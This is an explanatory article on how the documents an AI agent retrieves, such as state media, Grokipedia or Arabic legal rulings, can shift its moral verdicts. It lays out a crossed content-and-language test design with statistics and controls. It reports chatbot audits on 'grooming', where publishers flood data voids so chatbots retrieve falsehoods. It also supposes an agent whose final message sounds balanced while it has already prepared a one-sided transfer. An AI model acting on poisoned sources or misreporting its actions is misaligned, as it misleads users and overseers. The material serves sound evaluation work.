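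In 16 countries, state-controlled outlets received 1.01 times the share of citations that their web traffic would predict, while commercial outlets with similar traffic received only 0.61 times the predicted share. The imbalance therefore comes mainly from the systems citing commercial news too little, and they may not favor state media as such. Perhaps commercial publishers more often charge readers or block AI companies from copying their pages. If so, a government could gain influence over chatbots just by keeping its news free and open to them.

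State media can also make up a large part of the text available in a language. Li, Haider and colleagues, who used state media as the corpus in their experiment on territorial disputes, found that state outlets supplied up to 17.8% of the text in web collections for some smaller languages, with Uyghur the highest. A company that built a Uyghur corpus from ordinary web pages would include a lot of government material without intending to.

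In another audit, the language of the question made little difference. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports on 300 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek to questions about the war in Ukraine, asked in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Of these answers, 18% cited sources that the researchers attributed to the Russian state. The number that did so ranged from 9 out of 60 in French and German to 12 out of 60 in Spanish and Italian.

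The two audits are compatible because the second included no questions in Russian. A question in Italian is no more likely than one in French to lead a search toward Russian news sites. Chatbots also readily cite articles written in a different language from the question. ChatGPT cited the same English article from the Russian outlet RT, republished on an Azerbaijani site, in answer to questions in Italian, Spanish and German.

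The wording of the question mattered more. Neutral questions led to Russian state sources 11% of the time, questions that assumed a pro-Russian view 18% of the time, and requests for evidence to support such a view 24% of the time. An agent that reads about recruitment problems in Ukraine might next search for examples of forced conscription, a slanted request that its user never made.

### Pages written for chatbots to find

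Only two links in the 300 answers led to the Pravda network, although NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. NewsGuard attributed this to "grooming", in which a publisher floods the web with falsehoods so that chatbots will learn or retrieve them.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested that explanation in April 2025. Researchers in Britain and Switzerland put 13 English prompts to four chatbots, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each country. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda site to support a false claim. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from prompts about obscure details, such as specific claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. Prompts about well-known false claims, which reputable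 outlets had already debunked, produced almost none.

The researchers attribute this to data voids, subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages. This explanation overlaps with grooming, because a publisher can look for data voids and fill them. But the audit suggests that the number of pages a publisher produces matters less than whether anyone else has written about the subject. Agents may be more exposed than the chatbots in the audit because they break a question into many specific searches. If only one organization has published on how local courts treat a sister's claim to a house, that organization supplies the agent's evidence, whatever its motives.

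False claims also seem to depend on language. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) audited ten chatbots in seven languages. They found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, and more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. They suggest that the chatbots had to rely on poorer sources and state-controlled accounts. But the failure rate also counts refusals to answer, so a chatbot could have a high failure rate in a language without making any false claims.

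Chatbots did better in a test from August 2026. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. They repeated the stories uncritically less often than ordinary search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The questions in these audits differ too much to show how far chatbots have improved, but the 33% figure from early 2025 is a poor guide to what a user would see now.

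These audits counted citations or false claims, neither of which is a value shift. A false report can change a chatbot's verdict without changing its values, just as a different inheritance law can. A citation to state media is even weaker evidence, because a chatbot may cite an article to reject it. The audits show that the language and wording of a question can determine which publisher an agent reads. Experiments with political news show that a publisher's selection of true facts can then carry over into the answer. No audit has yet traced both steps and checked whether the chatbot's moral verdict changed.

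### An encyclopedia with a different editor

Grokipedia allows a cleaner comparison because it covers many of the same subjects as English Wikipedia, in the same language but under different control. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025, and Musk presented it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considered politically biased. According to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), xAI's model Grok writes and revises the articles and chooses their sources. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the text.

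In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) found that much of Grokipedia's text closely follows Wikipedia. The articles differed most on elected officials and controversial subjects, where a change of slant would matter most. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, including dozens of citations to sites such as Infowars and the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront.

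Chatbots already cite Grokipedia. Law (2026), in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, counted 356,200 citations to Grokipedia and 24.9 million to Wikipedia in AI answers collected by Ahrefs, a marketing-software company. That is about one citation to Grokipedia for every 70 to Wikipedia. Search engines sent Grokipedia only one visitor for every 1,615 they sent to Wikipedia. Relative to this search traffic, chatbots cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia, so it may reach more people through AI answers than its site traffic suggests.

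Most of the Grokipedia citations came from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, so text written by one company's model is entering its competitors' answers. OpenAI could train a model carefully on a contested subject and still have it repeat an article that Grok wrote. The effect on judgments is unknown, because Law's figures count citations and don't show whether the Wikipedia article would have led to a different answer. On most subjects it probably wouldn't have, since the two articles are so similar.

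### Should the answers vary?

The case for variation is strongest where laws and institutions differ. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) tested seven American and Chinese models and found that the language of the question, English or Chinese, affected which country's institutions they assumed. A Chinese speaker in California could therefore get advice that applies only in China. Choosing the corpus by where the person lives would help, without requiring the model to hold different values in different places.

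Some people also want an agent's values to vary. In their view, giving everyone the same moral advice isn't neutral, because the advice still reflects someone's values. The ten models in *LLMs and Cultural Values* leaned toward the views of a few rich countries regardless of who built them. A family that has always divided property by religious rules might reasonably prefer an adviser that takes those rules seriously, and a local corpus is an inexpensive way to provide one.

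But people within a country or a religion hold different values. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) notes that the World Values Survey captures a country's mainstream views, not the whole range. A system that follows the mainstream will serve dissenters badly, and they may need outside advice most. Matching people by demographics, as ValuesRAG does, makes this problem worse in a dispute. The brother and sister differ in sex and perhaps in age, education and faith. If each asked about the house, the system could retrieve profiles of similar men for him and similar women for her, and judge the same act by two standards.

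Variation between offices raises a similar problem of equal treatment. Two families with the same facts, under the same law, could receive opposite recommendations because they live on different sides of a city. Human mediators disagree too, but a family can ask a mediator for reasons and request a different mediator. The family can't easily challenge a document it has never seen, or find out whether the mediation service, a search provider or an editor was responsible for it.

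Maristany de las Casas recommends that chatbot companies block Russian state sources or label them. Blocking would keep propaganda out of the answers, but it would also give the companies another editorial power that users can't see. Labels leave the source visible so that readers can judge it, though an agent that acts on what it reads may never show the label to anyone. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* proposes that chatbots ask which jurisdiction applies, state which one an answer assumes, or briefly set out several. The paper calls for tests of these ideas, since extra questions and longer answers burden users.

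The mediation service could go further and ask the brother and sister to agree in advance on the rules the system should apply, as the parties to a contract can choose the law that governs it. Answers would still vary between families, but the differences would come from a choice both siblings had made and could see. This would not protect a sister whose relatives had pressured her to accept rules that favor her brother, so the caseworker would have to speak to her alone first.

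## How to test whether an agent's judgments depend on its corpus

Before connecting either collection, the mediation service could give one agent the same dilemmas with English documents and with Arabic documents, then compare its verdicts. Most of the work is designing the comparison so that any difference in the verdicts has only one plausible cause.

### Deciding what may vary

Testers need to set their criteria before the test, because once they have seen the results they can explain away almost any difference as local custom. OpenAI's published rules are a useful starting point. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), the company allows localization, the adaptation of a product to a country, to change ChatGPT's language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". Bans on enabling severe harms such as persecution apply everywhere, and ChatGPT must tell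 users when it leaves something out for legal reasons. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, only legal compliance can justify a local exception to the more binding principles.

These rules cover facts and harms. They don't settle whether two people may receive different moral verdicts on the same facts, so the mediation service has to decide that itself. It might choose these criteria:

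| What the agent does | May it differ between corpora? |
|---|---|
| Refuses to help the brother hide the house | No |
| Gives a verdict when the question states the facts, the law and the rules both siblings accept | No |
| Chooses a law when the question leaves it open | Yes, if it names the law |
| Describes local customs | Yes, if it says whose they are |
| Chooses its tone and level of detail | Yes |

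The second criterion is the most debatable. It allows for local custom, which the siblings can include in their agreed rules. But a document may contain a good argument that the agent had not considered, so if the agent fails this criterion, the tester should read the documents before concluding that the agent is at fault.

The service also needs to decide how large a difference it will tolerate. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured how retraining changed two models' behavior and planned the experiments around a threshold of 5 percentage points for "no effect". That threshold might be reasonable for verdicts on contested dilemmas, but a single repeatable failure to refuse a request for help with serious harm may be too many.

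### Crossing content origin with document language

Suppose the tester has 100 dilemmas. For each one, bilingual reviewers who haven't seen any verdicts choose five passages from the English collection and five from the Arabic one. They apply the same standard of relevance to both, since otherwise the Arabic passages might have less effect only because they are less relevant. The tester then translates each set into the other language, which gives four conditions. The questions, the agent's reasoning and its answers stay in English throughout.

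This table gives invented results. Each figure is the share of dilemmas in which the agent approved of what the person did.

| Origin of the passages | Shown in English | Shown in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| English collection | 62% | 58% |
| Arabic collection | 50% | 47% |

The two offices correspond to the 62% and the 47%, and a simple comparison would find only the gap of 15 points between them. The other two conditions make it possible to divide that gap. The effect of content is the average difference between the rows, and the effect of language is the average difference between the columns:

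content = [(62 − 50) + (58 − 47)] / 2 = 11.5 points

language = [(62 − 58) + (50 − 47)] / 2 = 3.5 points

The two effects always add up to the raw gap. Here, content accounts for about three quarters of the gap, so translating the Arabic collection into English would leave most of it in place.

The averages are only meaningful if the effect of language is similar for both collections. The interaction measures how far it differs:

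interaction = (62 − 58) − (50 − 47) = 1 point

An interaction of 1 point is negligible. If the last figure in the table were 35% instead of 47%, switching to Arabic would lower approval by 4 points for the English collection and 15 for the Arabic one, and the average of 9.5 would not be accurate for either. This could happen if a translator had turned obligations in the Arabic rulings into recommendations, making the English versions milder than the originals.

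Some models don't follow an instruction to reason in English, so the instruction alone is not enough. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, began the model's reasoning with a word in the required language, such as "Primero" for Spanish. Whatever the method, the tester should check the language of the output. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) measured the share of answers in the expected language. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved the answers but often lowered that share.

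Fixing the reasoning language also prevents Arabic documents from changing a verdict by leading the model to reason in Arabic. The tester should therefore repeat the experiment and let the model choose its reasoning language. If the language effect grows and the model has often switched to Arabic, the switch is a likely cause. A further run with the model forced to reason in French would show whether the effect is specific to Arabic or occurs with any move away from English. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* used French as a control because it was neither the language of the documents nor one the model was trained to reason in.

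### Why averages hide reversals

The same 15-point gap can result from few or many changed verdicts. Suppose that when the tester replaced the English collection with the Arabic one, the agent switched from approval to disapproval on 18 dilemmas and from disapproval to approval on 3. The net gap is 15 points, and 21 verdicts changed. If the agent had switched on 40 dilemmas one way and 25 the other, the gap would still be 15 points, but 65 verdicts would have changed. With 30 changes each way, the gap would be zero, and a tester who looked only at averages would conclude that the corpus made no difference.

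The number of changes also determines how precise the estimate is. If b verdicts change one way, c change the other way and n is the number of dilemmas, the standard error of the net gap is:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With 18 and 3 changes, this is:

√(21 − 15² / 100) / 100 = √18.75 / 100 = 0.043, or 4.3 points

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.5 to 23.5 points. With 40 changes in one direction and 25 in the other, the interval would run from −0.5 to 30.5, so the same 15-point gap would be compatible with no effect.

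This calculation is paired, meaning it compares the two verdicts on each dilemma. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing whenever two systems answer the same questions, because some questions are harder than others for both. If the tester treated the 62% and the 47% as coming from unrelated sets of dilemmas, the interval would widen to 1.4 to 28.6 points. For an effect that combines all four conditions, such as the 11.5 points for content, the tester calculates the effect for each dilemma, then divides the standard deviation of those 100 values by √100 to get the standard error.

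McNemar's test, a standard significance test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the verdicts that changed:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 15 / √21 = 3.3

If the corpus had no average effect, a value this large would arise in about one in a thousand tests. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios. They found the traditional exact version too cautious and recommended a slightly corrected version, the mid-p test, which gives p = 0.0009 here.

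A sample of 100 dilemmas is enough to detect the raw gap but not the effect of language. When the English passages were translated into Arabic, approval fell from 62% to 58%. Even if only four verdicts changed, all in the same direction, the mid-p value would be 0.06. Kaplan explains that the smallest effect a test will detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. Detecting a 3.5-point language effect that often in a single comparison therefore requires a standard error of 1.25 points, which takes about 630 dilemmas if one verdict in ten changes.

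The division into content and language also applies only to averages. On a single dilemma, either change might be enough to reverse the verdict. Li and colleagues varied the language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning separately. For half of the Reddit dilemmas on which a model's verdict differed between all-English and all-Chinese conditions, changing either language alone was enough to flip the verdict. A tester should list which changes flip the verdict on each dilemma, since translation alone is unlikely to fix a case that flips under either one.

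### Measuring the noise floor

The tester runs each condition again with the same passages to find out how many verdicts change by chance alone. Kaplan did this with 40 versions and settings of the models. The two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Random changes tend to cancel out in the net gap, but every one of them adds to the number of flips. Suppose that repeating a condition changes 8 verdicts in 100. The 21 flips between the collections then exceed the noise floor by 13. This excess has an exact interpretation:

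flip rate between corpora − flip rate between repeats = average of (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the agent approves in a given dilemma with each corpus, and the repeat rate is the average for the two corpora. If every probability had fallen by 0.15, the expected excess would be about 2 flips per 100 dilemmas, since 0.15² is 0.0225. An excess of 13 suggests that the corpus had a large effect on some dilemmas and little on the rest. The tester can find the dilemmas that were affected by running each one several times with each corpus. A drop from nine approvals in ten runs to two is probably real, while a drop from six to four could easily be noise.

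How much repetition helps depends on the agent. In Miller's example, answering every question twice reduces the variance of the average by a third, and answering four times halves it. More repetition can't reduce it by more than two thirds in total, because the choice of questions also adds variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that randomness in the answers usually contributed more variance than the choice of questions. On a programming test with 164 questions, pairing the models' results by question and averaging repeated answers reduced the difference needed for statistical significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

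Miller advises against turning off random sampling unless the agent will run that way in practice. Without sampling, the agent always gives its most likely answer. A dilemma in which it would otherwise approve 60% of the time would count as approved every time, so a small change in its leaning could look like a complete reversal.

Repeated runs also cannot replace additional dilemmas. Ten runs in each of four conditions produce 4,000 verdicts about only 100 dilemmas, and treating those verdicts as independent can understate the standard error. In Miller's example of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the standard error was 0.86 points when the 2,500 versions were treated as independent and 1.62 when the translations of each problem were grouped. The software library *evalci* (2026) does paired and grouped calculations of this kind.

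### Controls

The crossed design still leaves several other explanations for a gap. Each of these controls addresses one of them:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| No passages, with otherwise identical instructions | The agent would have given the same verdicts anyway |
| Irrelevant passages, some in English and some in Arabic | Any added text, or any Arabic text, changes verdicts |
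| The same number of passages from each origin, of similar length | One collection supplied more material |
| Passages translated into the other language and back | Translation errors changed the verdicts |
| Shuffled passages and answer options | The agent favored whatever came first |
| Judges who don't know the condition | The judges scored what they expected to find |
| A passage that openly argues for one verdict | The agent ignores its documents, or the test can't detect a shift |

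Several studies of refusals changed the instructions along with the documents. The tester can avoid this in the no-passage condition by keeping the template and leaving the space for documents empty. RAG-Safety-Bench, which compared useful, related and random documents, is a good model for the irrelevant passages.

The agent reads original passages in the English condition and translated ones in the Arabic condition, so translation could change its judgments even if the language itself doesn't. A tester can check for this by translating the English passages into Arabic and back. If approval falls from 62% with the originals to 59% with the back-translated passages, translation could explain most of a 4-point drop found with the Arabic passages. Translating twice probably distorts the text more than translating once, so this check may overstate the effect of translation.

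The tester should also check the translations directly. *Isolating the Language Shell* (2026) did this for worked solutions to mathematics problems by comparing the equations in the two versions. A language model then examined every pair whose equations differed noticeably and a random sample of the rest. It found no added or missing information in at least 98.8% of the pairs it examined. For legal rulings, a tester could instead compare the shares, dates, parties and, most importantly, the words that distinguish a duty from a permission.

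Li and colleagues checked whether translation preserved the dilemmas' moral content by having language models rate how strongly each dilemma involved considerations such as harm and loyalty. The ratings of the originals and translations correlated at 0.83 or more. Leaving the translated passages unpolished is safer than having a model rewrite them. *Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system* (2025) warns that an earlier system's rewriting step could alter facts and make irrelevant passages look relevant.

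Judges can introduce their own language effect. In the *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government institutes from several countries tested two agents. Two automated judges disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and mostly disagreed more in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili than in other languages. To reduce the need for judging, the tester could require the agent to end with one of a few fixed verdicts, and ask both whether the son was wrong and whether he was right. Before judges assess the agent's explanations, the tester could remove the names of sources so that the judges can't guess which collection the agent read.

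Kaplan offers a precedent for the last control in the table. To check that the test could detect a shift, Kaplan retrained models on medical advice with a known share of harmful answers. The results are also a reason to run a corpus test both with and without extended reasoning. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, one model gave self-interested or evasive answers more often than after training on correct advice, by only about 1 percentage point with reasoning on but by 30 points with it off. Retrieval may not work the same way, but a test run only with reasoning on could miss a shift that appears when an operator turns reasoning off to save money.

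### From fixed passages to a working agent

The tester should first give the agent fixed passages instead of having it search, because a live search can fail for reasons unrelated to judgment. *The Cross-Lingual Cost* (2025) found that retrieval was a major bottleneck in systems with Arabic and English documents, mainly when the question and the document were in different languages. If the agent never finds the Arabic ruling on fixed shares, its verdict can't show how it would have weighed that ruling.

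In the second stage, the tester connects the search system and replaces the four sets of passages with four collections: the English and Arabic originals and a full translation of each. A collection and its translation contain the same documents, so a retriever unaffected by language would return the same passages from both. The smaller the share of passages that match, the more language affects the search. If language affects verdicts clearly more than it did with fixed passages, the likely reason is that the search returned different passages.

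The third stage gives the agent a task with several steps, such as researching the dispute and drafting a settlement. The tester should score the agent's actions as well as its final message, which can sound balanced even if the agent has already prepared a transfer of the house to the son. Useful records include the terms of the draft, whether the agent recommended a lawyer, and the language of every search and every document it opened. An agent might approve of the same conduct in both offices but search only in English in one of them, an early sign that its verdicts could diverge on harder cases.

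Seah and colleagues describe such a test, in which the institutes gave agents tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information in nine languages, not including Arabic. They scored the whole sequence of reasoning, tool use and output, which mattered when an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. The human annotators counted that as a failure, but some automated judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

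Translation was harder than in a question-and-answer test. Sometimes a task used a translated name but the lookup tool had only the original, so the lookup failed. Agents also failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks in English, so a tester should count technical failures separately from judgments. With 156 tasks per language and one run of each, a difference of 2 percentage points was about three tasks, so the institutes gave more weight to patterns of behavior than to exact rates. An agent that searches 25 times can take many different paths, so it probably needs more repeated runs than a single-turn system does.

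### Dilemmas that already exist

A tester could draw the 100 dilemmas from existing sets instead of writing them from scratch. The suite that Farid and colleagues assembled is available in Arabic. So is one of its components, UniMoral, which Kumar (2025) describes in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* UniMoral includes the moral and cultural profiles of the people who judged the dilemmas. *Geometry of Values* (2026) also uses dilemmas in Arabic. However, no published set found so far comes with matching English and Arabic passages.

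Other sets have better checks but no Arabic. *Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has 2,170 scenarios verified by bilingual annotators. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses only nine dilemmas but presents each in 48 different orders of options and considerations, which is a good example of shuffling. Lee, Kwon and colleagues adapted 345 English situations to the cultures of five other languages, for instance by replacing Amazon with Naver or Kakao in Korean. The set has 1,852 situations across the six languages.

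| Source of dilemmas | Arabic | Check on the translation | What it lacks for this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid and colleagues | Yes | Automated check for changes in meaning | Contested cases in some of its parts |
| Kumar | Yes | Human judgments collected in each language | One answer key for all languages |
| *Geometry of Values* | Yes | Back-translation and native speakers, on a small sample | Cultural adaptation and a full check |
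| Li and colleagues | No | Moral ratings, similarity scores and bilingual spot checks | Any language besides English and Chinese |
| Zhou and colleagues | No | Bilingual annotators and a second translation | Ambiguous cases, which the researchers removed |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | No | Native speakers and back-translation | Enough dilemmas |
| Lee and colleagues | No | Native speakers revised the adapted texts | Identical facts in every language |

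The lack of ambiguous cases is a serious problem, because documents are most likely to change a verdict when the agent could reasonably go either way. Cultural adaptation makes a dilemma more natural for local readers, but it also changes the case, so a different verdict no longer shows inconsistency. The 847 Reddit dilemmas that Li and colleagues used may be the best starting point for the mediation service, since most concern family conflicts. The questions can stay in English for the main test. The tester would need to add the place and the applicable law to each dilemma, find passages on it in both collections, and leave out any dilemma that only one covers.

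### Reporting the result

A report on the invented example should give all four approval rates so that readers can recalculate the effects. It should state that replacing the English collection with the Arabic one lowered approval by 15 points (95% interval 6.5 to 23.5), and that 18 verdicts changed one way and 3 the other. It should also give the noise floor, the estimates for content and language with their own intervals, and the number of refusals and unusable answers in each condition. If the agent refuses more often with one collection, dropping the dilemmas it refused could hide a real effect or create a false one.

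Results should be broken down by topic as well as reported overall. Kaplan found shifts concentrated in particular kinds of behavior, which a single score across all of them would have missed. The Arabic rulings might similarly affect verdicts on inheritance but not on care for elderly parents. If the test covers several document languages, *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) provides a way to separate differences between languages from variation due to test items and repeated runs.

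An agent should pass only if the whole 90% interval for the gap lies within the tolerance chosen at the start. A result of "no significant difference" is not enough, because a small test can miss a large effect. For example, if the tolerance is ±5 points and the measured gap is 1 point, a standard error of 2 points gives an interval from −2.3 to 4.3, and the agent passes. With a standard error of 4 points, the interval runs from −5.6 to 7.6, and the test is inconclusive.

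The report also needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the test, including the exact model, its reasoning setting, the instructions, the search software, the translation method and dated copies of both collections.

### Acting on a failure

The stage at which a gap first appears suggests what to change. If the content of fixed passages causes it, the service can add missing sources or correct outdated ones. It can also instruct the agent to attribute each rule to its source and to apply only the law and the agreed rules stated in the question. If the language of fixed passages causes the gap, the problem is probably in the model or the language it reasons in. If the gap appears only with live search, the retriever or reranker is the first thing to check. If it appears only in the full agent, the search instructions may be at fault, for example because they never require a search in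 Arabic. If irrelevant passages change the verdicts as much as relevant ones do, changing the sources is unlikely to help, and the service may need another model.

Changing one thing at a time shows which change worked. The retest should use new dilemmas, since the service could otherwise tune its instructions to the old ones. New dilemmas also help correct for chance in the first result. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the behavior that seemed to change most shifted by about 18 points, but with newly written questions it shifted by 12.

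A smaller gap isn't always an improvement, because the agent might now ignore its documents, decline to give verdicts, or give the same wrong answer in both offices. The retest should therefore include factual questions that the agent can answer only from the documents, and a lawyer should check a sample of its verdicts. The service should repeat the test whenever it updates a collection. It should also run the test on a regular schedule, because developers sometimes update a model without changing its name.
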